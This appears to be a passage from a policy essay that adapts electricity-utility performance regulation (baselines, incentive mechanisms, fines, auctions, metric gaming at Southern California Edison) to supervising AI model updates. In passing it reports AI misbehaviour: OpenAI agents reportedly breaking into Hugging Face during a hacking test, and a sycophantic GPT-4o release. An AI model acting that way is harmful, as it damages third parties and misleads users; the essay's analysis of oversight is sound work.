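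A regulator also has to decide what counts as a good or bad year, and can base this on the company's own record. Crowley and colleagues combined data from Indiana's five large electricity companies into one imaginary company. Its SAIDI averaged 114.44 minutes from 2010 to 2017, with a standard deviation of 8.89, so they set the limit for acceptable performance at the sum of the two, 123.33 minutes.

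The imaginary company would have exceeded that limit in four of the next six years. If nothing had changed, results more than one standard deviation above the average should occur in about one year out of six. Either service had worsened or the old average no longer described normal conditions, and SAIDI alone can't show which.

Regulators can instead compare a company with its peers in the same year. This keeps the baseline current, and the company can't make its own target easier by performing badly. However, a company operating in forests and mountains will look worse than one on a treeless plain unless the regulator adjusts for the difference, and the parties can argue about the adjustment. The regulator can also set a level as a matter of policy. *Improving Utility Performance Incentives in the United States* (LeBel, Shipley and colleagues, 2023) argues that the right baseline is often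 hard to establish, which makes it hard to show that incentives have achieved anything.

Since any baseline is uncertain, many regulators put a neutral zone around it. *Performance-Based Regulation in a High Distributed Energy Resources Future* (Lowry and Woolf, 2016) gives the example of a 60-minute target with no reward or penalty between 58 and 62 minutes. The zone's width is often one standard deviation of past results.

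A supervisor of AI models would have trouble with the first two methods. No chatbot has five years of comparable history, and there are too few leading developers for a reliable peer average. The supervisor would probably have to combine a limit set by policy with tests comparing each new model with a stored copy of an earlier one.

### Five candidates for AI

SAIDI is usable as a performance metric because customers care about it, the company can influence it, and engineers can measure it the same way each year. Perplexity meets the last two conditions, but it isn't directly connected to what happens to users. Lowry and Woolf also want someone independent to collect or verify the data, which is important because companies can falsify it.

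Regulators disagree about how much influence a company needs over an outcome before incentives are tied to it. ATCO, a utility in Alberta, proposed leaving six kinds of interruption out of its reliability score, including planned outages, failures of outside supply and major event days. New York's regulator rejected the argument that incentives should cover only what a utility directly controls or strongly influences, because it considered a focus on outcomes more effective. An AI developer might want to exclude from its score conversations in which users deliberately attack its safeguards. New York's approach seems better here, since safeguards are partly meant to resist attacks.

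The table applies the three conditions to AI.

| Metric | Who holds the data | What to count | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses per million sampled conversations | The developer | Replies in a random sample of real use that break a written standard | Reviewers disagree, and the standard changes |
| Confirmed incidents | Users, doctors, courts and the developer | Cases in which an investigator finds that the model contributed to harm | Better reporting can look like worse safety |
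| Success rate in a standing safeguard test | Whoever runs the test | Difficult prompts that the model handles properly | The prompts differ from ordinary use and may leak into training |
| Time to detect a fault | The developer | Hours from a faulty release to the first confirmed alarm | Faults that nobody finds have no detection time |
| Time to roll back | Mainly the developer | Hours from the alarm until nobody is using the faulty version | The older version may have faults of its own |

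The safeguard test is a leading indicator, a measure that tends to worsen before harm occurs. The other four are outcome metrics, which measure what happened in use.

Confirmed incidents are closest to what the public cares about, but they may be the hardest to count. A utility usually learns of a large outage quickly, whereas a developer may never hear that its chatbot's advice contributed to an injury. Even if it does, someone has to judge how much the advice contributed. The count also has to be adjusted for use, because 15 incidents in 2 billion conversations is a better record than 10 in 1 billion. A new hotline for reporting incidents could double the number of reports even if the model became safer. Some of the worst harms may also be too rare to measure this way.

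### What OpenAI measured in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures on real use. OpenAI had retrained GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. It estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It checked in three ways how often the model's replies fell short of OpenAI's guidelines.

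The table shows the reduction in unsatisfactory replies. OpenAI reported the automated results as success rates, so the figures in that column are converted from those rates. For psychosis, mania and similar conditions, for example, success rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%.

| Topic | Real conversations | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
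| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

All nine figures show an improvement, so the update very probably helped. But if a supervisor had told OpenAI to halve its failures on each topic, it would have met the target on all three topics according to the first two columns, and on only one according to the clinicians. Part of the gap may arise because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the figures in the other columns are relative to an earlier GPT-5. The automated test also used deliberately difficult conversations, so its failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

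OpenAI published the percentage by which failure rates in real conversations had fallen, but not the rates themselves. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 100 failures per 1,000 sensitive conversations to 35, or from 10 to 3.5. A regulator would have the same problem if a utility reported a 65% fall in outage minutes without giving the number of minutes.

Finding the relevant conversations is difficult too. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. Out of 10 million messages, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Only about 8% of the flagged messages would be real cases, and a small change in the detector could greatly alter the reported total.

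People then have to judge the replies. The clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, whereas a utility can be nearly certain whether a house has power. OpenAI also warns that its definitions and methods will change, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. Such changes are reasonable in research, but they make regulation harder. A supervisor could ask the developer to keep one definition for the whole term and, if the definition does change, to score the same sample under both versions.

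### The o4-mini rollback

In June 2025, OpenAI detected a bad update through an outcome metric. It had released a new version of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, to improve the length of the model's replies. Automated monitoring then detected an increase in content flags, which a filter presumably puts on text that may break the rules. On June 6, less than a week after the release, OpenAI announced that it was going back to the earlier version.

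The monitor counted flags whatever their cause, so nobody had to predict how a change in reply length might go wrong. But a filter that looks for forbidden content might have missed GPT-4o's flattery.

There isn't much more to learn from the o4-mini case, because OpenAI's one-sentence notice doesn't give the size of the increase, the type of content or the number of people affected. If the new replies were longer, the filter had more text to flag, so part of the increase may not have reflected worse behavior. Rolling back was still sensible, since users lost little by returning to the old reply length.

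Average detection time also leaves out faults that the developer never finds. Suppose a developer releases ten faulty updates in a year, finds nine of the faults within a day and never finds the tenth. Its average detection time is less than a day. If it had searched harder and found the last fault after eight months, its average would have risen to more than three weeks. A supervisor could test the monitoring by adding invented harmful conversations to the monitored data without warning and timing how long the developer takes to detect them.

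Detection and rollback times could also go into an index like SAIDI:

fault days per user = sum of (days each fault lasted × users exposed) ÷ all users

A fault that affects every user for four days scores 4. One that lasts 25 days in a setting that 2% of users use scores 0.5. If the developer releases an update to 1% of users first and finds the fault after three days, it scores 0.03, so the index would favor cautious releases. The index would also need weights for severity, because a day of flattery is much less serious than a day of help with weapons. Choosing those weights requires judgment that SAIDI largely does not require.

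### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen conversations and find no harmful responses. The true rate of harmful responses, p, may still be above zero. If the conversations are independent, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the reviewers can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. If they find one harmful response, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

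To rule out harmful responses in more than one in a million conversations, reviewers need to read about 3 million conversations without finding a single harmful response. At a minute per conversation, that would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people. An automated reviewer would be much faster, but if it notices only 80% of harmful responses, it would need to check 3.75 million conversations and find no harmful responses to support the same claim.

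Frequent updates make this much harder. If the developer replaces the model every Monday and reviewers can check 100,000 conversations a week, the lowest limit they can set on any version's rate of harmful responses is 30 per million, even if they find none. At that rate, a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day could produce 2,100 harmful responses in a week. To lower the limit to one per million within the week, the supervisor would need 1,250 full-time reviewers.

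Reviewers can save a lot of work by concentrating on conversations where harm is likely. If a given harm can arise in only 1% of conversations and a filter can pick those out, finding no harm in 30,000 of them is enough to rule out an overall rate above one in a million. For this to work, the filter must miss very few of these conversations. Reviewers would still want to check some of the remaining conversations, in case the harm occurs where nobody expected it.

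The calculation also assumes that conversations are independent, which they often aren't. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines a safety system for a nuclear power plant and finds that this assumption can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic". Without independence, software with an unacceptably high failure rate can still be very likely to pass every test in a long series. Salako and Zhao propose more cautious limits that account for the assessor's doubts about independence.

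A chatbot's failures could cluster by user or by day. If conversations come in groups of 20 that always succeed or fail together, three million of them provide only as much evidence as 150,000 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one per million to 20 per million. A clean sample from March also provides little reassurance about a trick that users discover in April.

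### Combining evidence from several versions

Thirty weekly samples of 100,000 would add up to the necessary 3 million conversations, but they would come from 30 different versions. If all the samples are clean, the reviewers can be 95% confident that the average rate across the versions was no higher than one in a million. Without further evidence, their upper limit for the newest version's rate is still 30 per million.

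*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) notes that assessors have long used the failure history of older systems to judge new ones, typically for mechanical equipment, and that software makes this harder. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the old system's record can support claims about its replacement if there is evidence that the new system is "no worse" than the old one.

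If none of the 29 updates raised the rate, the newest of the 30 versions has the lowest rate, or ties for it, so the limit of one in a million applies to it too. But the reviewers need to be very sure about each update. If they are 99% sure that each one did not raise the rate, and the updates are independent, they can be only about 75% sure that none did. At 99.9% per update, they can be about 97% sure.

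Test scores alone will rarely justify that much confidence, because detecting small changes takes very large samples. Reviewers usually have to base their argument on what the update did. Fixing how a model handles images is unlikely to affect how it answers typed questions about poisons, so reviewers can probably keep the old evidence on those questions. After further training, they should start a new count, at least for the most serious harms, unless they have strong evidence that the model is no worse.

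Supervisors also need a rule for counting a failure that has been repaired. Suppose reviewers find one harmful response in the first 100,000 conversations, the developer fixes the cause, and the next 900,000 are clean. If reviewers restart the count after the repair, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.3 per million. If they keep the whole record and assume that the repair changed nothing, the limit is 4.7 per million. If the failure had come near the end, restarting the count would have given the higher limit. A cautious supervisor would calculate both limits and use the higher one.

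### Rules that a regulator can enforce

Even a well-measured metric can make a poor rule if developers can get around it. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) worked out which rules a regulator can enforce when it sees a model's results but not its inner workings. In their setup, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a license whose value depends on the evidence about its model. Ideally, every developer that breaks the rule would expect to lose money and stay out, while every compliant developer could expect to make money.

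They proved that this is possible only if every random mixture of failing models also fails and if a model exactly on the limit counts as failing. Mathematicians call a set of probability distributions with these properties a credal set.

Suppose a rule allows harmful responses in at most 1.2% of English conversations and 1.2% of Spanish ones. Model A has a rate of 2% in English and zero in Spanish, and model B has the reverse, so both fail. If the developer sends each conversation to A or B at random, the rate is 1% in both languages and the mixture passes, although neither model has improved.

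No license can admit the mixture while keeping out both of the models it contains. Suppose the entry fee is $15 million and the mixture's expected earnings from a license are $16 million. Half the mixture's conversations come from each model, so $16 million is the average of A's and B's expected earnings from the same license. At least one model's expected earnings must therefore exceed the fee. The regulator has to either admit a failing model or shut out a mixture that passes.

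A limit on the average doesn't have this problem. If half the conversations are in each language, A and B both have an average rate of 1%, and so does any mixture of them. If the limit is 0.8%, they all fail. Rules that use averages can therefore satisfy the theorem, but rules about the worst-served group usually don't. Most checklists don't either, even if each item would be enforceable by itself.

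It's debatable whether the mixture in this example is cheating. Users in both languages get a rate of 1%, so a regulator who cares only about outcomes might be satisfied. The theorem also applies to a license that values each piece of evidence separately. A regulator with large independent samples could estimate the English and Spanish rates separately and come close to enforcing both limits, but it would need new samples for each version.

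Singh and colleagues also show how a license could work with continuous monitoring. The developer in effect bets on its own model, and the value of the license rises or falls with each result. Suppose the rule is that fewer than 1% of responses may be harmful. One possible bet multiplies the value by 1.005 after each harmless response and by 0.505 after each harmful one. After 1,000 conversations, a license that started at $1 is worth:

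| Harmful responses | Value of the license |
|---|---|
| 2 | about $37 |
| 10 | about $0.15 |
| 20 | less than $0.001 |

If the true rate is 1% or more, the expected value never rises above the original dollar, however long the monitoring lasts. This holds even if the developer keeps replacing the model, provided every version has a rate that high. But if 20 good versions come first, the license could be worth so much that one bad week hardly matters. A supervisor of weekly updates would need to start a separate bet for each version or limit how much value carries over.

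The theorem is a problem for drift limits, because separate limits for the most serious harms amount to a checklist. Singh and colleagues offer two solutions. The regulator can replace the checklist with a weighted average, which lets good results on one harm make up for bad results on another, or it can refuse any mixture of failing models, which would turn away some developers that comply. The weighted average is probably good enough for flattery or an irritating tone, but for help with biological weapons it would be better to turn away a few compliant developers.

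## Rewards and penalties when no regulator sets the prices

Utility commissions use performance incentive mechanisms to reward or penalize utilities financially based on metrics. The money passes through customers' bills, which the commission controls. An AI supervisor doesn't control what developers charge, so it would need other ways to reward good scores and punish bad ones.

### From a score to a sum of money

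Most mechanisms have a target, a neutral zone around it, a rate for each unit outside the zone and a cap on the total. Suppose a commission sets a hypothetical company a target of 100 outage minutes per customer a year, with a neutral zone from 90 to 110. The commission estimates that each avoided minute is worth $500,000 to all customers combined, and gives the company 40% of that value. The company earns $200,000 for every minute below 90 and pays the same for every minute above 110, up to $2 million either way.

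If the company's score is 84 minutes, it earns $1.2 million. Its customers go without power for 16 fewer minutes than the target, which is worth $8 million to them, so they gain $6.8 million after the reward. At 80 minutes the company reaches the cap, and the mechanism gives it no reason to improve further.

The 40% share is a compromise. *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector* (Brown and Sappington, 2023) explains that a company will choose the best level of service if its reward for each unit equals the full value to customers. With only 40% of that value, the invented company would not make a repair that costs $300,000 and saves a minute, although customers would gain $500,000. With the full value, it would make the repair, but customers would pay the company everything that each minute below 90 was worth to them. A commission can ease this problem by offering the reward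 for only a few years, after which customers stop paying for the improvement.

The example also assumes that the company's own work reduced outages. If mild weather would have brought them down to 84 minutes anyway, customers paid the company $1.2 million for an improvement it didn't cause.

### Hawaii's mechanisms

Hawaiian Electric serves Oahu and owns the companies that serve Maui and Hawaii Island. Under its *Performance Incentive Mechanism Provision* (2021), as amended in 2026, Hawaiian Electric's target for outages caused by its power lines is 57.66 minutes per customer. The company pays no penalty up to 62.92 minutes. Above that, the penalty grows by about $278,000 a minute until it reaches the cap of $1,463,066 at 68.18 minutes. The company earns no reward for beating the target.

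Other mechanisms offer rewards as well as penalties. Hawaiian Electric Industries' *Electric utility segment* (2025) gives the three companies' combined results for 2024.

| What the commission measured | Most the companies could gain or lose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outages caused by power lines | Lose $3.6 million | −$1.0 million |
| Outages caused by power stations | Lose about $1.0 million | −$0.1 million |
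| Speed of answering calls | Gain or lose $1.4 million | 0 |
| Time to connect small solar and battery systems | Gain $3.0 million or lose $0.9 million | +$2.4 million |
| Renewable power beyond the state's goal | Gain $10 per megawatt-hour | +$1.9 million |
| Savings on costs outside the main revenue formula | Gain 20% of the savings | +$2.8 million |
| An earlier round of renewable power purchases | Varies | +$0.2 million |
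| Total | | +$6.2 million |

The incentive for connecting solar systems looks like a success. On Oahu in 2024, the company could earn $350,000 for an average of 18 business days or less, another $700,000 for 15 or less, and another $1,050,000 for 12 or less. According to the Hawaii Public Utilities Commission's *Briefing on Performance-Based Regulation in Hawaii* (2025), the average was 10.55 days, 65% shorter than in 2020. The company claimed the full $2.1 million, or about $600 for each of the 3,458 systems it connected. Connection time was a good target for an incentive because the measure counted only steps that the company controlled, and dates are easy to record. Still, nobody knows how much faster the company would have become without the money.

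An incentive for smart meters achieved almost nothing. Hawaiian Electric could earn up to $1.4 million a year on Oahu if enough customers used at least two smart-meter features, such as alerts about high usage. The lowest target for 2023 was 20% of customers, but the result was 0.015%. The commission paid no reward in any of the three years. Either the target was out of reach or the company decided it wasn't worth the effort, and in both cases a larger reward might not have helped much.

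These sums are small for a utility. The three companies earned net rewards of $7.5 million before tax for 2025 (Hawaiian Electric Industries, 2026), less than 5% of their $168 million profit that year (Hawaiian Electric Industries, *HEI Reports Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results*, 2026). Managers told investors to expect a net loss from the incentives for 2026 (The Motley Fool, *Hawaiian Electric (HE) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

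LeBel and colleagues describe the evidence on performance incentives as mixed. Berg and Jeong found in 1991 that incentives for running power stations well made no significant difference, whereas Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka found in 2010 that utilities with incentives for service quality had shorter outages. LeBel and colleagues consider small incentives a common reason for modest results. They suggest lowering the return that every utility receives and letting good performers earn the difference back, which could make rewards much larger without raising bills overall. As of 2023, they knew of no state that had seriously tried this.

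Hawaii also had to change its outage penalty because it conflicted with safety. After the 2023 Maui wildfires, the companies used settings on some lines that cut the power quickly or keep it off after a fault. These settings reduce the risk of fire but cause more outages, so the penalty would have charged the companies for using them. The commission left those lines out of the score, and in April 2026 it refused a request to suspend the penalty for all the others. An AI supervisor could make the same mistake by rewarding a developer for answering more requests while asking it to strengthen its safeguards.

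The fires also exposed a weakness in profit sharing. Hawaii's companies are allowed a return of 9.5% on shareholders' money, and they keep or absorb the whole difference if the actual return is between 6.5% and 12.5%. They split the next 1.5 percentage points equally with customers, who take 90% of anything beyond that. A company that made 15% would therefore keep 13.35%. The rule is symmetrical, so customers also make up part of the shortfall when the return is below 6.5%. About three weeks after the fires began, the commission suspended the rule because it could have charged customers for the companies' wildfire losses without a review. If an AI developer ever shares its gains from good safety with the public, the arrangement shouldn't also make the public cover losses caused by bad safety.

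### Why companies argue for easy targets

The regulatory economist Kenneth Costello collected the main objections to these mechanisms in *How Performance-Based Regulation for Utilities Can Go Wrong* (The Regulatory Review, May 2026). The most serious objection is about how the baseline is set. A company knows better than the regulator what it could achieve, so it will propose a target it can easily beat, and it may justify that target by claiming constraints that don't exist. If the invented company could reach 85 outage minutes without any effort but persuades the commission that 100 is realistic, it earns $1 million a year.

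Costello also worries that the regulator may blame managers for outages they couldn't have prevented, and that a strong incentive in one area can draw money away from others. A company might, for example, overspend on safety and neglect its costs. The reward may also exceed the benefit to customers, as has happened with some badly designed mechanisms, and Costello thinks the regulator should then change or end the mechanism. Costello still thinks performance-based regulation can benefit customers if regulators design and run it well.

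Brown and Sappington start from the same gap in knowledge but treat it as a reason to use incentives. A regulator that dictates a company's methods needs to know about technology, costs and what customers want. With incentives, it can leave some decisions about methods to the company, which knows more about these things. Comparisons with similar companies, shorter plans and profit sharing reduce the problem of a biased baseline but don't remove it.

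A more inventive solution is to offer a menu of terms. Suppose a regulator can't tell whether a company needs to spend $80 million or $100 million. If it allows every company $100 million, one that needs only $80 million keeps $20 million. The regulator could instead let each company choose between a fixed budget of $90 million and repayment of whatever it spends.

| What the company needs to spend | Result with the fixed budget | Result with repayment | Likely choice |
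|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | Gains $10 million | Breaks even | Fixed budget |
| $100 million | Loses $10 million | Breaks even | Repayment |

The cheaper company reveals its lower costs by choosing the fixed budget, and its customers save $10 million. But the other company has little reason to keep its costs at $100 million once the regulator has agreed to repay them. Britain's Ofgem used a more gradual menu for electricity networks. The more investment a company chose, the lower its rate of return and the smaller the share of savings it could keep, so a company that needed less investment had a reason to say so.

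Explicit menus are still uncommon. Brown and Sappington give several possible reasons: menus are harder to design than a single plan, they sometimes add little, and regulators may fear looking weak if the company picks its own terms.

An AI supervisor could also offer a menu. Suppose a developer can either wait for a review of every material update, or release updates at once after posting a $500 million bond, which it loses if investigators find a serious fault within the year. Waiting would cost it $50 million a year. A developer that puts its chance of a serious fault at 2% expects to lose $10 million on the bond and will post it, while one that puts the chance at 20% expects to lose $100 million and will accept the reviews. The supervisor would learn something from this choice about how likely the developer thinks a serious fault is.

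However, developers also differ in how much they gain from speed. If waiting would cost the riskier developer $200 million because a rival is close behind, it will choose the bond too, and the supervisor may wrongly take that choice as a sign of confidence. The menu also works only if developers can judge their own risks. OpenAI was confident enough to release the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so it might well have posted the bond.

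### Should AI be a public utility?

Governments could give a supervisor the powers of a utility commission by making AI a public utility. The economic argument for this is that a frontier model is extremely expensive to train but fairly cheap to offer to one more user, and an electricity network has roughly the same cost structure. The law professor Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, partly because of their high fixed costs. A commission could require developers to serve everyone on fair terms, and could reward good safety through the prices it allows.

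The safety argument for regulated monopoly is perhaps better than the economic one. An exclusive territory would remove much of the pressure to race, because a company whose customers can't switch to a rival gains little by releasing a product a month early.

The arguments against price control are stronger for now. Brown and Sappington would use regulation in place of competition only where competition is prohibitively expensive. Unlike a second set of power lines, a second AI developer offers users a different product and gives the first a reason to improve. Several companies already bear the expense of competing at the frontier. The case for price control would be stronger if one of them pulled so far ahead that the others gave up.

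Price control would also create problems of its own. If a commission allowed developers a generous return on their capital, it would encourage them to build more data centers, which could speed up the development of more dangerous models. The commission would also have to set a fair price for a product that changes every week. An exclusive franchise would give one company control of a powerful technology and leave the supervisor with no rivals to compare it with. Unlike a power line, a model can serve customers from another country, and if its developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it.

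A government can reject price control and still supervise an industry. In many parts of the United States, power stations now compete to sell electricity while the networks remain monopolies. Federal regulators still discipline sellers that behave anticompetitively, and if a seller has a lot of market power, they cap its bids at an estimate of its costs.

Competition might even allow heavier penalties. LeBel and colleagues explain that the US Constitution generally requires a commission to approve enough revenue to cover a utility's reasonable operating costs, taxes and payment for capital. Penalties are also limited in practice, because a utility that can't make a normal profit may stop investing, and its customers have nowhere else to go. AI developers have no guaranteed revenue, and if one failed, most of its users could switch to a competitor. A government that depends on a developer's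 models, or fears losing the industry to another country, may still hesitate to punish the developer severely.

### Rewards other than higher prices

Developers might value saving time more than any other reward. If an update is expected to add $10 million a week to profit, permission to skip a six-week review is worth $60 million and costs taxpayers nothing. This reward is also worth most to the developers in the greatest hurry, who probably need the strongest incentive.

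Hawaii's utilities can propose a small trial of a new technology or program, and the commission aims to decide within 45 days. If it takes no action by then, the trial counts as approved. The utilities can generally recover no more than $10 million a year from customers for these trials, which makes automatic approval fairly safe. An AI supervisor could similarly let a developer with a good record release an update to 1% of its users immediately, and to the rest after a week if the supervisor had not objected.

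A developer's good record comes from earlier versions and may not predict the safety of the next one. A developer that has made 50 harmless changes to its chatbot's tone has shown little about the safety of a new model that can break into computer networks. The exemption should therefore cover only the kinds of update for which the developer earned it, and should end automatically after a serious fault.

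Governments can also use their purchasing contracts to require a developer to announce every update, keep the previous version available and pay compensation for faults. This needs no new regulator and would be easy to start. But the government's leverage depends on how much the developer wants the contract, and the terms may protect only the government's own version of the product. Brown and Sappington describe similar difficulties when companies bid for the right to run a power network: there may be few qualified bidders, the buyer can't specify every aspect of performance in advance, and monitoring is expensive.

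Tax credits could reach developers that don't sell to the government. But they would use public money, and an ordinary credit is worth little to a company that makes no taxable profit. Credits would suit small developers better than the largest ones, which spend so much on training that a credit big enough to influence them would be hard to justify to taxpayers.

### An auction for approval

A minimum standard gives developers no reason to do better than pass. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a contest to change that. It works as follows:

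1. The regulator announces a minimum safety score and an extra reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend on safety and submits its model.
3. The regulator bans models below the minimum and puts the rest into random pairs.
4. Both models in a pair can go on sale, but only the one with the higher score earns the extra reward.

Economists call this kind of contest an all-pay auction, because the losers can't recover what they spent. Suppose the minimum score costs $100 million to reach and the extra reward is worth $40 million. If another $10 million of safety work would raise a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, that work is worth 30% of $40 million, or $12 million, which is more than it costs. Under a simple minimum standard, the developer would earn nothing from the extra work.

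Bornstein and colleagues proved that rational developers who take part in their auction model will exceed the minimum standard. In their experiments, the auction raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler rules. A strict standard without a reward can drive developers away.

The result assumes that the regulator and developers test on the same kind of data, that a single number can summarize safety, and that a higher score always costs more. It also assumes that each developer knows roughly how the others' valuations are distributed, but not what any particular rival stands to gain. These assumptions are reasonable for something like the filtering power of a face mask, which Bornstein and colleagues use as an example, but they fit a chatbot less well. A developer can sometimes make a model safer at little cost by removing a feature, and it may be able to raise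 its score without making the model safer.

Another difficulty is that with only four developers at the frontier, there would be two pairs, and the companies could agree not to try too hard. The contest also has a single round, while chatbots change constantly, so a supervisor could hold it once or twice a year for major models and use drift limits in between.

The supervisors' incentives matter too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies buy supervision from competing private regulators. The model assumes that companies and regulators gradually copy whatever strategy pays best. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe behavior, careful regulators can lose their income, because companies behave well under close scrutiny and there is nothing to catch. The regulators then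 stop investing in better tests. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. This is a better incentive, but it requires someone else who can discover what the regulators missed.

### Can a penalty outweigh the gain from an early release?

One advantage of lawsuits over performance incentives is that nobody has to choose a metric beforehand. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident that July, when the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test of their hacking abilities. According to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on that claim. A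 measure of harmful responses to ChatGPT's users would not have covered the incident, because it happened during an internal test.

But a lawsuit can take years, and whoever sues has to prove that the developer's conduct caused the harm. Proving this is easier when agents break into a named company than when a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly worse advice. A developer may also lack the money to pay for a very large disaster. Liability is therefore a useful addition to regular supervision, but it is too slow and uncertain to control weekly updates.

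Fines require less proof of harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Penalties under California's SB 53 are much smaller, at most $1 million per violation.

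A fine deters a developer only if

chance of the fine × amount of the fine > profit from breaking the rule

Suppose a developer had a turnover of €20 billion last year, so the largest possible European fine is €600 million. If it would make an extra €100 million by skipping a six-week review, a one-in-six chance of the maximum fine cancels the gain. If it would make €300 million, the chance has to be one in two to cancel it. If an early release wins customers who stay for years and bring in more than €600 million, the developer still gains even if it is certain to pay the maximum fine.

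The fine is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, the maximum is 3% of the previous year's turnover, so if the developer's revenue has since tripled to €60 billion, the fine is at most 1% of current revenue. Second, the fine may come long after the gain. At a discount rate of 8%, a €600 million fine paid in three years is worth about €476 million today, and a fast-growing company would probably discount it more heavily. Under SB 53, a developer that gained $100 million from a violation could be fined at most 1% of that gain.

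Restricting sales is a much greater threat. If a quarter of the developer's €60 billion comes from the European Union, about two weeks without those sales would cost it as much revenue as the maximum fine. A developer can't escape the restriction by moving its head office elsewhere if it still wants European customers. But those customers would lose the product too, so regulators may be reluctant to restrict sales except in an emergency.

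A supervisor might do better to set penalties as delays rather than sums of money. If a developer gains six weeks by skipping a review and has a 50% chance of being caught, a 12-week delay to its next major release would roughly cancel the advantage. With a 20% chance, the delay would have to be 30 weeks. The supervisor wouldn't need to know how much a week is worth, because a delay hurts a developer more if it gains more from speed. This would partly solve the information problem that utility regulators face.

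The calculation assumes that a week is worth about as much later as it is now, but a developer might break the rule for one crucial release and accept a delay to a less important one. The delay would also have to exempt urgent repairs, or the supervisor would be forcing people to use a version with known faults.

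## Misreported results and distorted metrics

Once a reward, a penalty or a quicker release depends on a score, a company has a reason to raise the score whether or not its service improves. Suppose a regulator rewards a utility for answering 80% of customers' calls within 30 seconds. Staff could falsify the answering times. Managers could move people from repairs to the phones, which would raise the score but prolong power outages. Staff could also pick up every call in time and immediately put the caller on hold. The score would be accurate, but it would no longer show whether customers get help quickly. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

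An audit of the phone records would catch the invented times but find nothing wrong with the transferred staff or the callers on hold. It also would not reveal an inflated baseline, which distorts the target before anyone measures the results. A supervisor therefore needs several remedies and has to know which problem each one solves.

### Southern California Edison's surveys and injury records

Southern California Edison, which supplies electricity to 13 million people, operated under a performance plan from 1997 to 2003. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had turned to such plans partly because it thought cost-of-service regulation had become too complex. The CPUC's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008) describes how two of the plan's service incentives went wrong.

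One incentive rewarded customer satisfaction. An outside firm, Maritz Research, phoned customers and asked them to rate Edison from 1 to 5, or 5+ if they were delighted. The target was for 64% of the ratings to be 5 or 5+, averaged over four parts of the company. Each percentage point beyond the first three above or below the target was worth $2 million, up to $10 million a year. The other incentive rewarded worker safety. Its target was 13 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, counting first-aid cases as well as the more serious injuries that employers must record by law.

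Maritz was independent, but it got its phone numbers from Edison. Edison's planners, who design customers' connections to the grid, entered those numbers, and their bosses judged them by the survey. Some planners left out or scrambled the numbers of customers who seemed unhappy. Others entered their own number, or that of a relative or a friendlier contact. Managers also told planners to "sell the survey", which could mean handing out "5+" mugs or telling customers that anything below a 5 was a failing grade. One planner had to answer the phone with "Five-plus is a must." Meter readers pressed a button after talking to a customer to make that customer eligible for the survey, and nobody could check whether they pressed it after unpleasant conversations.

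The injury figures were wrong mainly because they left out many injuries. In 2002 Edison reported 72 first-aid cases company-wide, while the records of a single site, Mohave, contained another 185. Adding only those would have raised the company's total injury count from 371 to 556. Workers sometimes did not report injuries out of toughness, but safety bonuses also discouraged reporting, especially when one person's injury could cost the whole group its bonus. Some supervisors encouraged or tolerated ways of hiding injuries, such as recording lost time as sick leave or vacation.

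The commission thought Edison should have noticed that its injury data were wrong. Edison reported fewer first-aid cases than serious injuries every year from 1997 to 2002, although first-aid cases should be far more common. In 1999, its own auditors found that the previous year's log had omitted more than 100 recordable injuries. Including them changed a reported fall of 8% to a rise of at least 4%, but Edison continued to claim safety rewards.

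The false results also affected later targets. For 2002 the commission raised the satisfaction target to 69%, the average of the latest nine years of surveys, and lowered the injury target to 9.8 based on recent figures. It lowered the injury target again in 2003, to 8.6. Employees who had exaggerated their results now had to meet targets that reflected those results, which probably increased the pressure on them.

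### Two anonymous letters

The manipulation went on for about seven years before the commission heard of it. In March 2003 a senior vice president at Edison received an anonymous letter alleging that planners were supplying wrong phone numbers and that managers knew. Edison's auditors investigated and concluded that any problems were inadvertent. A second letter, in November, made more serious allegations. Edison then hired outside lawyers and began an investigation that included interviews with about 258 employees. In March 2004 it told the commission what it had found so far.

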